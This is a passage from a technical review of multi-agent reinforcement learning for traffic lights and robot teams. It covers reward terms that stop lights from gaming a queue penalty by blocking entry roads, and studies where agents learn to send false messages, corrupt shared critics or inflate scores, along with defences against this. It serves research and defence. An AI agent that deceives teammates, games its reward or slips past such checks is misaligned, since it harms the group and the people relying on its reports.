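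### Rewards that would discourage blocking

Better measures can reveal blocked roads after training, but the lights will keep blocking them unless the reward changes. One option is to add the waiting term from the 2019 grid reward, which counted each second of waiting as much as 0.2 queuing cars. In the example with 40 cars, blocking the entry road gained 20 points per step, which the waiting term would cancel once the first car had stood there for 100 seconds.

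The term would limit the blockage without removing it. The entry road has room for four cars, so if the light released one every 25 seconds, each car would spend about 100 seconds there. The waiting penalty would then never exceed 20, even if the cars had spent half an hour outside the map before reaching the road.

Rewarding only short waits can also produce long queues. *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (2026) compared several rewards and found that the one for waiting time led to an average of 79.8 queuing vehicles, against 13.6 for a queue reward. A reward for differences in waiting time kept queues as short as the queue reward did, with a mean wait of 4.4 seconds instead of 9.3. The paper's own momentum-based reward had the shortest queues and the most finished trips, but its lead was small (664 trips against 654 for the queue reward).

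Many traffic researchers use a reward called pressure, which compares traffic on the roads into an intersection with traffic on the roads out. In *LightSim* (2026), a controller at a single intersection kept queues shorter when trained on pressure than on queue length itself. Its total queue penalty was 16,762 with pressure, 25,099 with queue length and 41,435 with throughput. But a single intersection has no inner network to protect, so this experiment can't show whether pressure would prevent a group of controllers from blocking entry roads.

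It might not, because pressure doesn't count drivers waiting outside the network. If four cars stand on the entry road and eight on the road beyond it, the pressure is 4 − 8 = −4, which favours keeping the light red, whether nobody or 36 drivers are waiting outside. *Generalized Phase Pressure Control Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2025) corrects a different weakness. A plain difference is zero for any two equal queues, short or long, so the paper's version also reflects the absolute amount of traffic. That version still measures only cars on the roads.

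In *Control of traffic light timing using decentralized deep reinforcement learning*, Maske, Chu and Kalabic (2020) tested several rewards on a simulation of Monaco. Chu was also first author of the NeurComm paper, published the same year. They preferred a reward related to the average time vehicles spend in the network, with some modifications to help training. This is much closer to what drivers want than queue length. However, a car that cannot enter spends no time in the network, so its wait may still go uncounted.

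The perimeter-control agents mentioned earlier lose one point of reward for each entry road whose occupancy reaches a critical level. This discourages blocking, but the penalty is the same whether one car or a hundred cars are waiting behind that road.

A more complete solution is to count every car that has set out and not arrived, wherever it is. *Timing Sensitivity in Actuated Traffic Signal Control* (2026) uses a measure of this kind to evaluate controllers:

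Y = (1 / N_offered) × ∫ [ N_road(t) + N_entry(t) + N_lost(t) ] dt

N_offered is the number of trips the measure averages over. The other terms count the cars on the road, the cars waiting to enter, and the cars the simulator removed before they arrived. A controller cannot lower Y by moving cars from the road to the entry queue, because both count equally. For a given set of trips and starting traffic, the total depends only on how many cars have arrived by each moment. In the example, letting the cars in scores −24 and blocking the road scores −40, so the lights would learn to let them in.

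This count would be easy to get from a simulator for use as a training reward, and the lights would not need it after training. But it would make learning harder, because a light at the edge cannot observe cars outside the map, and its critic would have to predict penalties caused by a queue that is missing from its inputs. Adding the length of the outside queue to those inputs might solve this, but on a real street it would require detectors further out.

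## From 2020: one agent misleads the others through the shared channel

NeurComm's traffic lights in Monaco all had the same objective, so none could gain by misleading another. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained a team to cooperate through learned messages, then replaced one member with an agent that trained only on its own reward and who could gain by misleading the others. The new agent learned to send false messages and more than doubled its score, but it lost this advantage once the team retrained. In 2021 and 2022, other researchers attacked consensus learning and corrupted messages directly. The defences they proposed work best when most of an agent's neighbours are honest.

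### Whose advantage counts

Blumenkamp and Prorok's agents move on a grid and observe only the cells around them. Each agent encodes its observation as a vector and sends the vector to every agent within a certain distance. The agents relay this information over several links, combine what they receive, and turn the result into action probabilities. The channel is differentiable, as in NeurComm.

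In ordinary actor-critic training, an agent's advantage makes its own last action more or less likely. Blumenkamp and Prorok added terms for the actions of all the other agents. For a cooperative agent i, the gradient is

gᵢ = average of Σⱼ ∇θ log πⱼ(aⱼ | z) × Aᵢ(s)

The sum runs over all agents j, including i. The observations of the whole group are z, and Aᵢ is agent i's advantage. The cooperative agents share one set of parameters θ, and each update adds up the gradients gᵢ of all members. The result is the same as for a single controller that chooses everyone's actions and receives the sum of everyone's rewards:

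total gradient = average of (Σᵢ Aᵢ) × ∇θ log [ π₁ × π₂ × … ]

For the self-interested agent n, the gradient is

gₙ = average of Σⱼ ∇θₙ log πⱼ(aⱼ | z) × Aₙ(s)

This sum also includes the other agents' actions, because those actions depend on agent n's messages. But the sum uses only agent n's advantage, and the update changes only agent n's parameters θₙ.

Suppose agent n sends a message, and a teammate that receives it turns back from an unexplored corridor. The advantage of turning back is +4 for agent n, −6 for the teammate and 0 for everyone else. The cooperative rule weights the update by the sum, −2, which makes the teammate less likely to turn back in that situation. The self-interested rule weights it by agent n's +4 alone, so the update changes agent n's message to make the teammate more likely to turn back, without changing the teammate's network.

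NeurComm's gradients also pass from a receiver's action to the sender's message, but they are scaled by the receiver's advantage, which is −6 here. The training rule therefore gives a sender no direct credit for what it gains when a neighbour acts against the neighbour's own interests, so results for the self-interested gradient do not automatically apply to NeurComm.

Blumenkamp and Prorok proved that the cooperative gradient converges to a local maximum of the group's total return, and the self-interested gradient to a local maximum of agent n's own return. The proofs assume slow updates and a particular kind of critic. Their experiments used a variant of PPO, a common policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update, so the proofs are only a guide to the experimental results.

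The self-interested gradient also passes through the teammates' networks, so computing it requires their weights. These are easy to get in a simulator, but someone who took over one robot in the field might not have them.

### The scores with and without messages

In the coverage task, six agents explore a 24-by-24 grid in which obstacles fill 40% of the cells. An agent earns one point for entering a cell that no agent has visited. In split coverage, a wall with a single gap divides the grid. The agents start on the left and earn points only on the right. In path planning, 16 agents share a 12-by-12 grid that resembles a warehouse. Only one agent can occupy a cell at a time, and each earns a point for every step it spends on its own goal, up to 50.

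The table gives the average return per agent over 100 test episodes.

| | Coverage | Split coverage | Path planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully cooperative team, with messages | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
| Fully cooperative team, without messages | 63.2 | 38.9 | 22.4 |
| Self-interested agent that sends messages | 103.7 | 90.9 | 37.7 |
| Its teammates | 45.6 | 34.8 | 8.9 |
| Self-interested agent that cannot send messages | 45.5 | 27.6 | 17.8 |
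| Its teammates | 58.6 | 47.5 | 28.0 |
| Self-interested agent after the team retrained | 32.9 | 10.4 | 5.6 |
| Its teammates | 60.8 | 50.8 | 27.1 |

The self-interested agent's return was 128% higher in coverage, 229% higher in split coverage and 112% higher in path planning when it could send messages. When it could not, it scored less than its teammates in all three tasks. Its advantage therefore came from influencing the others, not from better exploration or navigation. The 112% average may not describe a typical path-planning episode, because the agent's scores without messages had a mean of 17.8 and a standard deviation of 19.8.

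In coverage, the team's average fell from 67.1 to 45.6 when the self-interested agent joined and sent messages. Part of this drop seems to come from how the averages were calculated. Six agents averaging 67.1 points would total 403, but the grid has only about 346 free cells. Five agents would total 336, which is close to the group's total in the other coverage tests, so the cooperative average was probably taken over five agents. The same holds for split coverage. It is safer to compare the self-interested agent's teammates, who averaged 58.6 when it was silent and 45.6 when it sent messages, a drop of 22%.

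The false messages lowered the team's total return in path planning but not in split coverage. In split coverage, the six agents together earned about 265 points whether or not the self-interested agent sent messages, because it took cells that its teammates would otherwise have reached. In path planning, it gained 19.9 points, but its 15 teammates lost 19.1 each, or about 287 in all. A designer who measured only the total return would therefore miss the manipulation in split coverage.

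### Decoding the messages

To find out what the messages contained, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a decoder on 50,000 pairs of observations and messages from cooperative agents. The decoder takes a message and reconstructs the task-relevant part of the observation, such as which cells the sender has covered or where its goal is.

The reconstructions were accurate for cooperative agents and much less accurate for the self-interested agent. It sent false information about which cells it had visited in the coverage tasks, and about its goal in path planning. For example, it could benefit by reporting a corridor as already covered, so that teammates leave those cells for it to cover later.

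A poor reconstruction does not prove that a message is misleading, since the agent may have developed a different code. But its teammates still used networks trained on the old code. Blumenkamp and Prorok also trained a decoder on what each agent had computed from all its incoming messages, and found that the false messages had distorted the teammates' estimates of which cells the group had covered.

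No one trained the agent to deceive. The training rule ignored its teammates' rewards, and false messages turned out to raise its own.

### A team that could not respond

The cooperative team stopped learning before the self-interested agent began, so the team's reactions to any given message never changed while that agent trained. In coverage, the team trained for 20 million steps and the self-interested agent then trained for 40 million. The corresponding figures were 2 million and 15 million in split coverage, and 16 million and 35 million in path planning.

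These conditions favour a deceiver. They could occur in practice if one operator retrained its controller after everyone else's had gone into service. They do not describe a network in which all agents keep learning.

When Blumenkamp and Prorok let the team resume training alongside the self-interested agent, the manipulation stopped working. In the coverage task, the teammates' average return rose from 45.6 to 60.8, and the self-interested agent's return fell from 103.7 to 32.9. In all three tasks, the self-interested agent's final return was lower than when it could not send messages.

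Retraining has limits. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained the two sides in turns and left simultaneous training for future work. A deceiver that kept learning might have found new false messages. Retraining also needs rewards, which a traffic light running NeurComm no longer uses once it is installed. Its operators would first have to notice the problem and then reproduce the deceiver in a simulator.

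Manipulation also depended on competition. In another test, a wall confined the self-interested agent to exploring the left half of the grid and its teammates to exploring the right, though they could still communicate across it. Whether the agent could send messages made no difference to anyone's return. It had nothing to gain from its teammates' mistakes, so it didn't learn to mislead them.

Traffic lights compete for limited road space, and one light's green wave can fill another's queue. But when the spatial discount factor is close to 1, each light gains little from a neighbour's loss.

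### One critic replaces the average

Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021) showed in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* that a single agent can take over Zhang and colleagues' consensus method, in which neighbours average their critics. The agent trains its critic on its own reward and sends the result to its neighbours, but ignores what they send back. Zhang and colleagues had expected the method to withstand malicious attacks.

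In the earlier example, three agents in a line held the values 9, 3 and 0 and reached a consensus at 4. Suppose the agent with the 9 never changes its value.

| Round | Malicious agent | Middle agent | Far agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 4.7 | 2 |
| 20 | 9 | 8.6 | 8.4 |

Both honest agents approach 9, even the far agent, which never communicates with the malicious one. The honest agents still reach a consensus, so they could not detect the attack by checking whether they agree with each other.

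In the full algorithm, the agents also pool an estimate of the team's average reward. Figura and colleagues proved that both this estimate and the critics converge to the malicious agent's. The honest agents then improve their policies for the malicious agent's objective instead of the team's, and the network ends up at a local maximum of that objective. The proof covers one malicious agent and linear critics, and it assumes that every agent observes the global state.

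An experiment tested the attack with neural networks on a six-by-six grid, where five agents each had to reach a particular cell without colliding. In the example shown, all five reached their cells after 200 training episodes without an attacker, but with an attacker, only the attacker reached its cell. The attacker's reward depended on its own distance from its cell and its own collisions, so the other agents could help it only by keeping out of its way and had no reason to reach their own cells.

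The malicious agent can mislead the others without inventing false data. The parameters it shares may accurately estimate its own return, but the other agents treat them as an estimate for the whole team. The attack works during training, when the agents exchange critics, and the damage remains in their policies afterwards.

### Discarding the extremes

In a common defence, each agent discards the H largest and H smallest values it receives and averages the rest, where H is the number of malicious neighbours it should tolerate. If an agent has the values 3, 4, 5, 6 and 100, the plain average is 23.6. With H = 1, it discards 3 and 100 and averages the rest to get 5.

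When agents apply this rule to each parameter separately, an attacker can still push many parameters slightly in a harmful direction. In *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2021), Figura, Lin and colleagues therefore reduced each neighbour's parameters to a single number before trimming. Roughly, the number measures how far the neighbour's critic would correct the value of the current state. An attacker can influence only this number at each update, however many parameters it sends.

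They proved that the honest agents' critics then stay within a bounded distance of the correct solution, and that their policies approach a region around a local maximum of the honest agents' average return. The result holds if at most H of any honest agent's neighbours are malicious, the malicious agents' policies eventually settle, and the network has enough links. The region grows with the differences between honest agents' rewards. If all honest agents receive the same reward, false messages cannot shift the critics' final estimates.

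In a test with five agents, Figura and colleagues compared H = 0 (no trimming) with H = 1. They tried an attacker that pursued its own reward, a faulty agent that always sent the same values, and an attacker that tried to lower the others' returns. The honest agents performed poorly without trimming in every case and learned near-optimal policies with it. When all agents were honest, trimming made almost no difference to their performance in this small task.

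Discarding extreme values could do more harm in a road network, where an extreme value may be correct. If only one light has a serious jam nearby, its critic may differ sharply from the others, and its neighbours may discard what it sends. Every agent also needs at least three neighbours to tolerate one malicious neighbour. A light at the corner of a grid has only two, so it would have nothing left after discarding the larger and the smaller value. A vehicle in the middle of a platoon has the same problem.

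### A filter for corrupted messages

Other attacks change messages after training. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, took over one agent in a trained team. The agent kept acting as before, but a new network altered its outgoing messages. They trained this network to lower the team's reward while keeping the altered messages close to the originals, to make them hard to detect. This is closer to sabotage than to manipulation in the sense used so far, because the sender doesn't profit from the harm.

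In a hunting task with three CommNet agents, random changes to the messages hardly mattered. After training, the attack lowered the team's return by 40% in an easier version of the task and 33% in a harder one. So a team that copes with noisy messages can still be vulnerable to deliberately chosen ones.

Xue and colleagues defended the team with a two-part filter. A detector estimates which messages are malicious, and a second network replaces them with a reconstruction of what the sender would normally have sent. The filter has to be trained on example attacks in which the false messages and their originals are known. Disabling either part made the defence much worse.

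They also tested the filter on simulated road junctions, with cars that used a communication method named TarMAC.

| Successful runs | One junction, up to 5 cars | Four junctions, up to 20 cars |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.9% | 94.9% |
| Attack | 87.2% | 88.8% |
| Attack and filter | 96.4% | 93.2% |

On the simpler map, the attack raised the failure rate from 0.1% to 12.8%. The filter reduced it to 3.6%, which is a large improvement but still about 36 times the rate without an attack. The results on the larger map are less clear because their margins of error are seven to eight percentage points.

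The filter worked less well once the attacker could adapt to it. When Xue and colleagues froze the filter and retrained the attacker, the return in the hunting tasks fell again, by about 30% and 20%. As in Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment, but with the roles changed, the side being trained could adapt to an opponent that stayed fixed.

To prepare the filter for adaptive attackers, they trained a series of attackers and filters against each other and used a mixture of the resulting filters. With one attacker, this improved the expected return by 2% to 11%, depending on the task. The gain was modest and required training many more networks.

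### Voting over subsets of messages

A learned filter offers no guarantee against attacks it wasn't trained on. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, proposed a defence whose guarantee does not depend on how the attacker chooses its messages. In a group of N agents, each agent receives N − 1 messages, and an attacker may change up to C of them arbitrarily, where C must be less than half of N − 1.

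The agent first learns to act on k randomly chosen messages at a time. Once in use, it works out which action it would take for each possible set of k messages and chooses the most common one. If actions are continuous, such as a speed, it takes the median.

Suppose there are ten agents, k = 2, and two of the nine messages an agent receives are false. The agent can form 36 pairs of messages. Seven messages are honest, so 21 pairs are entirely honest and the other 15 contain at least one false message. An action that wins at least 16 votes must therefore have at least one vote from an honest pair.

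With three false messages, only 15 of the 36 pairs are honest. The false pairs are then the majority, and the agent would have to use k = 1 to keep the general guarantee.

The guarantee is only that the agent takes an action it could have chosen from some honest pair of messages, which may not be the best action given all nine. If the voting conditions hold at every step, the agent's return is no lower than the worst it could have had with randomly chosen honest pairs.

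For continuous actions, the median lies between values that honest messages suggest. This is usually safe for speed, because a car that could reasonably drive at 40 or 50 miles per hour can also drive at 45. It may be dangerous for steering when one honest pair suggests passing an obstacle on the left and another suggests passing it on the right.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on nine agents that searched for food and ten that managed stocks of goods. Under strong attacks, undefended agents sometimes did worse than agents that did not communicate. With voting and k = 2, one or two false senders barely lowered the victim's reward. With three, which the guarantee does not cover, the victim still did better than without the defence.

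However, the agent can combine less information this way. In the food task, agents with a larger k earned more reward when nobody attacked, but were easier to mislead. The agent also needs more computation. With ten agents and k = 2, it evaluates the policy 36 times per step. It can save time by voting over a random sample of the pairs, but the guarantee is then only probabilistic.

For traffic lights, the loss of information could be serious. A light with four neighbours can form six pairs of messages. If one neighbour sends false messages, only three pairs are honest, which is not a majority, so the light has to use k = 1, choosing a phase from each neighbour's message alone and then taking a vote. But a single message is not enough to decide whether the western or the eastern neighbour is more likely to send cars. A corner light has only two neighbours, so the guarantee does not cover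 even one false sender.

The method also relies on honest messages overlapping enough that different pairs of them suggest similar actions. This is plausible for agents that observe the same area or estimate the same demand, but neighbouring traffic lights report on different streets, and each light's action probabilities describe only its own behaviour.

*Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026) replaces learned messages with symbolic ones, which are meant to survive interference and to be readable. It argues that earlier defences, including Xue and colleagues' filter and Sun and colleagues' voting, usually add stages of communication, so training and deployment need more resources. *IBGP* (2024) treats robust communication as a version of the Byzantine generals problem, in which loyal commanders must agree on a plan although some of the others may be traitors. Attacks have also improved.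 *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) reports methods that do more damage to a single victim, particularly when the communication method is more robust.

### Could a false fingerprint do the same?

None of these studies tested falsified policy fingerprints. Blumenkamp and Prorok's agents sent encoded observations, the consensus agents sent critic parameters, and the other attacks changed learned messages or reports of what an agent had observed. How easily false action probabilities could mislead a neighbour is therefore unknown, although the way fingerprints work suggests some answers.

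In MA2C and NeurComm, a self-interested agent could not learn to falsify its fingerprint the way Blumenkamp and Prorok's agent learned to falsify its observations, because the fingerprint changes only if the agent acts differently. The agent could still exploit the one-step delay by giving action A a probability of 0.9, then dropping it to 0.2 while its neighbour responds to the old value. To do this, it would have to act for one step on the probabilities it wanted to show. A NeurComm agent could also mislead its neighbours through its hidden state.

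Someone who took over the light or its connection could send any fingerprint, but a neighbour that observed the light's actions could check it. If a light truthfully reported a probability of 0.9 for A on ten steps in a row, the chance of it choosing A at most twice would be about one in 2.7 million. A hidden state can't be checked this simply, because its numbers have no fixed meaning.

NeurComm's lights would need an extra message or detector for this check, since they receive their neighbours' actions only during training. The check would also take time to work. An attacker that sent accurate fingerprints on most steps and a false one only when it mattered most could pass the check for a long time.

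## Since 2021: controllers that predict, exchange or copy neighbours' policies

After NeurComm, researchers tried sharing predictions, suggestions and whole policy networks between neighbouring agents. Suggestion Sharing (2024) is the most similar to the fingerprint. Its agents send their own action probabilities along with the probabilities they suggest for their neighbours. In a 2025 method for very large groups, agents copy the networks of neighbours that report high scores. This speeds up learning, but a false score could spread a bad policy. Other recent systems coordinate well without sharing policies.

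### Sending a prediction

A fingerprint contains a neighbour's likely action, but the receiving light must still estimate how many cars that action will send its way. If the neighbour sends a prediction, it makes that estimate itself. *Scalable Model-based Policy Optimization for Decentralized Networked Systems* (Du, Ma and colleagues, 2022) trains agents to predict future states and send the predictions to their neighbours. *Efficient and scalable reinforcement learning for large-scale network control* (Ma and colleagues, 2024) also uses local models.

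Suppose a traffic light gives its eastbound phase a probability of 0.8, and one green phase would release six cars. The fingerprint contains only the 0.8, while a prediction could give the number of cars that will leave on average, 4.8. The agents don't share their policies here, but the prediction depends on the sender's policy and on traffic that the receiver can't observe.

Prediction errors can build up when a model uses its own output as the next input. If it overestimates the traffic by 10% at each step, it is 61% too high after five steps. But a receiver could compare a prediction with the number of cars that later arrive, so a false prediction should be easier to detect than a false hidden state.

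### Suggesting what a neighbour should do

Knowing a neighbour's policy helps an agent respond to it, but in some situations the best response harms the group. *Achieving Collective Welfare in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Suggestion Sharing* (Jin, Wei and Montana, 2024) presents a method for such cases. In one of its tasks, predators have to approach a prey. With two predators, each earns the following reward per step.

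| | Other predator approaches | Other predator stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | −1 | −4 |
| Stay away | 0 | −3 |

A predator earns one point more by staying away, whatever the other does, so a fingerprint would not change its choice. But each predator earns three points more when the other approaches.

In Suggestion Sharing, an agent learns its own policy and also a suggested policy for each neighbour. It trains both to raise its own return. Jin and colleagues describe the method as one in which agents exchange only suggestions, but the training rule also needs the agents' actual action probabilities, so neighbours exchange those too. In simplified form, agent i maximises

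objectiveᵢ = expected advantageᵢ − w · Σⱼ [ ‖πᵢⱼ − πⱼⱼ‖² + ‖πᵢᵢ − πⱼᵢ‖² ]

Here πᵢⱼ is the policy agent i suggests for neighbour j, and πⱼⱼ is j's actual policy. The expected advantage is calculated as if the neighbours followed agent i's suggestions. The penalty keeps those suggestions close to the neighbours' actual policies, and also pulls agent i's own policy πᵢᵢ towards the suggestions πⱼᵢ it receives. The weight w sets the strength of both effects. The full method also limits the size of each policy update, and applies a penalty only where pursuing the advantage would widen the gap between suggested and actual policies.

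The predator example shows how this can lead to cooperation. Suppose w = 5 and both predators start by approaching with probability 0.2. Each gains three points if the other approaches, so it suggests that the other raise its probability by 0.15, to 0.35. The other gains one point by staying away, so it settles 0.05 below the suggestion, at 0.30. In the next round, the suggestion is 0.45 and the policy is 0.40. After eight rounds, the suggestion is 1 and the policy is 0.95.

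The probability rises because the other predator gains more from an approach than the approaching predator loses. If the approaching predator lost four points instead of one, each suggestion would be only 0.15 above the current probability and each policy would settle 0.20 below the suggestion, so the predators would approach less and less. The suggestions therefore let an agent take its neighbour's reward into account without receiving it.

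Jin and colleagues ran their experiments five times on each of four tasks. In Cleanup, agents earn reward for eating apples, which grow only if an agent cleans a river, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly if agents pick too many in one place. The other two tasks were the pursuit, with eight predators, and a navigation task in which agents must reach their landmarks without colliding.

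Suggestion Sharing did as well as or better than methods in which agents share the weights of their policy networks, or the weights or outputs of their value networks. It also learned faster than the method that shares policy weights, which did better than both methods that share value information. Jin and colleagues think this may show that information about policies is more useful than information about values, but the methods also use the shared information differently, so the comparison only suggests this. In one task, agents that received extra reward for cooperative acts did best.

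They discussed reward sharing, including Chu and colleagues' spatial discounting, but did not test it because they assumed that agents would keep their rewards private. Their results therefore do not show whether suggestions work better than adding part of a neighbour's reward to an agent's own.

Jin and colleagues report how often the predators cooperated, as well as the return. With two predators, both approached the prey almost every time by the end of training. Removing the penalties sharply reduced returns, which shows that the penalties matter. But it doesn't separate the effect of the suggestions from that of the action probabilities, because the penalties use both.

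The method would be harder to use for traffic lights. It assumes that each agent observes the full state, and it needs a network for every suggested policy. A five-by-five grid of lights would need 625 networks if each light made suggestions to all the others, and would still need 105 if each made suggestions only to its direct neighbours.

Jin and colleagues also assume that agents send honest suggestions, and they propose reputation systems or incentives as possible safeguards. In the example, a predator could suggest an approach probability of 1 and never approach itself. If the other predator follows the rule and approaches with probability 0.95, the dishonest one loses only 0.15 points per step and the other loses 3.95, whereas each would lose 1 if they cooperated. Filtering out false messages might not prevent this, because a suggestion is a preference, with no fact to check. A neighbour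 could, however, compare the sender's stated action probabilities with its actions.

### Copying whole policies

In *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* (Benjamin and Abate, 2025), agents share their full policies. Mean-field control handles very large groups of interchangeable agents. An agent's reward depends on what it does and on how the population is distributed, for example how many agents are in each cell of a grid, but not on which agents are where. The aim is to maximise the population's average return.

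Each agent has its own Q-network, which determines its policy. In each of 150 rounds, the agents do the following:

1. They act for 20 steps and store their experience. They also exchange counts and rewards with agents in range, to estimate the population's distribution and average reward.
2. Each agent trains its network on its own experience, with the estimated average reward as its target.
3. All agents act for another 20 steps with their updated policies. Each adds up its own discounted rewards, and the total is its score σ.
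4. Each agent broadcasts its network and its score to the agents in range.
5. Each agent chooses one network from those it has received and its own, and continues with that one.

The probability of choosing agent j's network is

P(j) = exp(σⱼ / τ) / Σ exp(σₓ / τ)

The sum runs over all the networks the agent can choose from, and the temperature τ controls how strongly it prefers high scores. If three networks have scores of 6, 5 and 4, the agent chooses them with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% at τ = 1, but almost always takes the best at τ = 0.001. Benjamin and Abate raised the temperature from 0.001 to 1 over the course of training. Because the agents move, the set of neighbours in range keeps changing.

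The score uses an agent's own rewards, although the goal is to maximise the group's average return. With 500 agents, the average barely depends on any one of them, so training on it may reinforce an agent's poor action because the others did well. Scores based on the average would also hardly differ between agents. Copying networks with high individual scores can remove policies that learned to favour poor actions.

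This assumes that a policy that is good for its owner is also good for the group, which isn't true in the predator game. If one predator approaches and the other stays away, they score −4 and 0 for that step, so at τ = 1 the first would copy the second with a probability of 98%. Both would then stay away and lose 3 points each, when they could have lost only 1. Benjamin and Abate's theory covers games in which a policy's return depends on its basic quality and on how many other agents use it, so it leaves out such conflicts.

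Agents use a fingerprint to predict a neighbour's next action, but they don't use a copied network for this. Copying networks also requires interchangeable agents, so a traffic light with two phases could not adopt the network of one with six. It also involves sending far more data. Benjamin and Abate's networks work out at about 180,000 weights and biases each, compared with five numbers for a traffic light's fingerprint, although agents broadcast the networks only once per round.

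### Does copying help?

Benjamin and Abate tested the method with 500 agents on a 20-by-20 grid, in six games. Agents earned more by gathering in one place in two of the games, and by spreading out in the other four, for example around a ring or near a popular spot that loses its value when crowded. Benjamin and Abate varied the broadcast range from 20% to 100% of the grid's diagonal and ran each experiment five times.

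Agents that copied policies did much better than independent learners in every game and at every range. They also beat a central learner in all four games that rewarded spreading out. In the two gathering games, agents with shorter ranges did worse than the central learner, probably because they were slower to agree on one policy.

The central learner was a weak baseline because it gave the whole population one arbitrary agent's update, regardless of its quality. In the example with scores of 6, 5 and 4, an arbitrary choice averages 5, while copying at τ = 1 averages about 5.6. Benjamin and Abate proved that copying improves returns faster than this kind of central training if the scores rank the policies correctly and all agents end each round with the same policy. A central learner that compared all 500 updates, or trained on all agents' experience, would have been a stronger baseline.

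Their other experiments isolate the effect of copying better than most of the traffic studies did. When they gave all agents the true average reward, or the true distribution of the population, independent learners did not improve and copying agents did about as well as before. Copying policies therefore probably explains most of the advantage over independent learners.

In the games that rewarded spreading out, agents with shorter ranges generally did better than agents with longer ones, because less copying meant that more different policies survived. In one of these games, some populations improved when each communication link failed 90% of the time. The method was robust to such failures in all six games.

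Benjamin and Abate judged every experiment by the population's average return. Their games define the goal through the reward, so a mismatch like the one in Monaco is less likely, but the results don't show how the method would behave with an imperfect reward.

### What if a score is wrong?

A score based on 20 steps partly reflects luck, such as where an agent started. If 500 policies were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, with a normal distribution, the highest score would typically be about three standard deviations above the average, but an agent would gain nothing by copying the policy that earned it.

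Benjamin and Abate tested agents that always copy the network with the highest score. Returns were generally lower and varied more between runs, which they attribute to scores that did not rank the policies correctly. The copying agents still beat the other two methods in all but one game. A higher temperature reduces the harm from inaccurate scores because agents copy different networks, so the whole population is less likely to adopt one policy because of a lucky score.

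They did not test deliberately false scores, but some consequences are predictable from the algorithm. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less, so no honest score can exceed about 8.8. Suppose an agent can choose from 20 honest networks, each with a score of 5, and one network with a false score of 8.7. It would choose the one with the false score practically every time at the start of training, when τ = 0.001, and about two times in three at the end, when τ = 1.

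A dishonest agent could exploit this. In the game with the popular spot, it could broadcast a network that keeps others away from the spot, claim a high score for that network, and go there itself. It would have more direct control than the attacker in Figura and colleagues' consensus experiment, which had to pull its neighbours' critics towards its own over many rounds, because a neighbour would adopt the broadcast policy in a single step.

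The false score would not last, because every agent measures a new score in the next round. An agent that had copied the bad network would then discover the network's true performance, and could replace it if a neighbour still had a better one. Good networks would survive elsewhere if the broadcast range were short, but if it covered the whole grid, most agents could adopt the bad network at once, and the attacker could repeat the false claim every round. If agents passed networks on several times per round, they would also pass on the false score before anyone had checked it.

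Discarding the highest scores, as in the trimming defence for critics, would also discard the best policies, which the method depends on spreading. A receiver could instead test a network for 20 steps before adopting it, but testing 20 candidates would take 400 steps per round. Even then, a network could behave well during the test and badly in some rare situation.

### Averaging, copying or sharing experience

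*Neighbor-Based Decentralized Training Strategies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Malucelli, Domini and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways for neighbours to learn from each other. Four agents trained to collect items scattered over a plane, and each communicated with its two nearest neighbours. With averaging, an agent averaged its Q-network's weights with those of its neighbours. With copying, it copied the network of the neighbour with the highest recent reward. With experience sharing, it added some of its neighbours' stored steps to its own replay memory, without exchanging policies.

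| Method | What neighbours share | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | network weights | comparable to central training |
| Copying | network weights and recent reward | similar to independent learners |
| Experience sharing | stored steps | comparable to central training |

The agents trained for 50 episodes with each of ten random seeds. Malucelli and colleagues also measured how many steps the agents needed to collect all the items, and the methods compared much as they did on reward. They then tested the trained policies with 8, 16 and 32 agents. Independent learners took longer and were less consistent, while averaging and experience sharing did about as well as central training. Copying again did no better than independent learning.

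Agents can therefore learn from each other without sharing policies. Experience sharing did about as well as averaging and required much less data. But it reveals what a neighbour observed and did, so it is not necessarily more private.

Copying clearly succeeded in Benjamin and Abate's experiments but failed here, and Malucelli and colleagues suggest that their own version was too simple. In their formula, an agent chooses only among its neighbours' networks, not its own. An agent with a recent reward of 10 would therefore copy a neighbour with 6 if its other neighbour had 4. Each agent also had only two networks to choose from, whereas an agent in a population of 500 may have dozens.

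The reward may also have made the choice less reliable. Each agent received 100 points for every visible item that any group member collected, so its recent reward was a poor guide to the quality of its own policy. Benjamin and Abate avoided this problem by scoring agents on their individual returns.

The averaging formula is also odd because it adds a fraction of the neighbours' average to an agent's weights without first reducing those weights. If three agents all had a weight of 2 and the fraction was 0.5, the weight would grow to 3, although a true average would leave it at 2. The experiments presumably used a corrected version, since repeated growth of this kind would make the networks useless.

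Agents can instead average their value estimates, which lets them keep their policies private. *Networked Agents in the Dark* (Varela, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) describes DNA-MARL, in which agents estimate the value of a state for the whole team by communicating with their neighbours over a network whose links change. Each agent collects its own rewards and observes only part of the environment, whereas Zhang and colleagues' earlier consensus method required agents to observe the global state.

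### Robots and quadcopters that keep their policies to themselves

Action probabilities are not always the most useful message. In a mixed robot team, for example, a drone with a camera and a ground robot without one have different actions, so the ground robot would first have to learn what the drone's probabilities mean. It may also have more need to know what the drone can see than what the drone will do.

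In *Heterogeneous Policy Networks for Composite Robot Team Communication and Coordination* (Seraj, Paleja and colleagues, 2026), a newly posted manuscript of work from 2024, robots therefore learn a common code. Each class of robot has its own encoder and decoder, and training shapes the messages end to end, as in DIAL. Binary messages reduce the amount of data by a factor of 200. The robots don't exchange policies or action probabilities.

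Seraj and colleagues report gains of 5.84% to 707.65% over the next-best method, depending on the team and the task. When they tested noisy communication, performance fell by only 4.57% with a poor signal. They also demonstrated the method on physical robots. Random noise is much easier to handle than deliberately false messages, though, as the attacks on CommNet showed.

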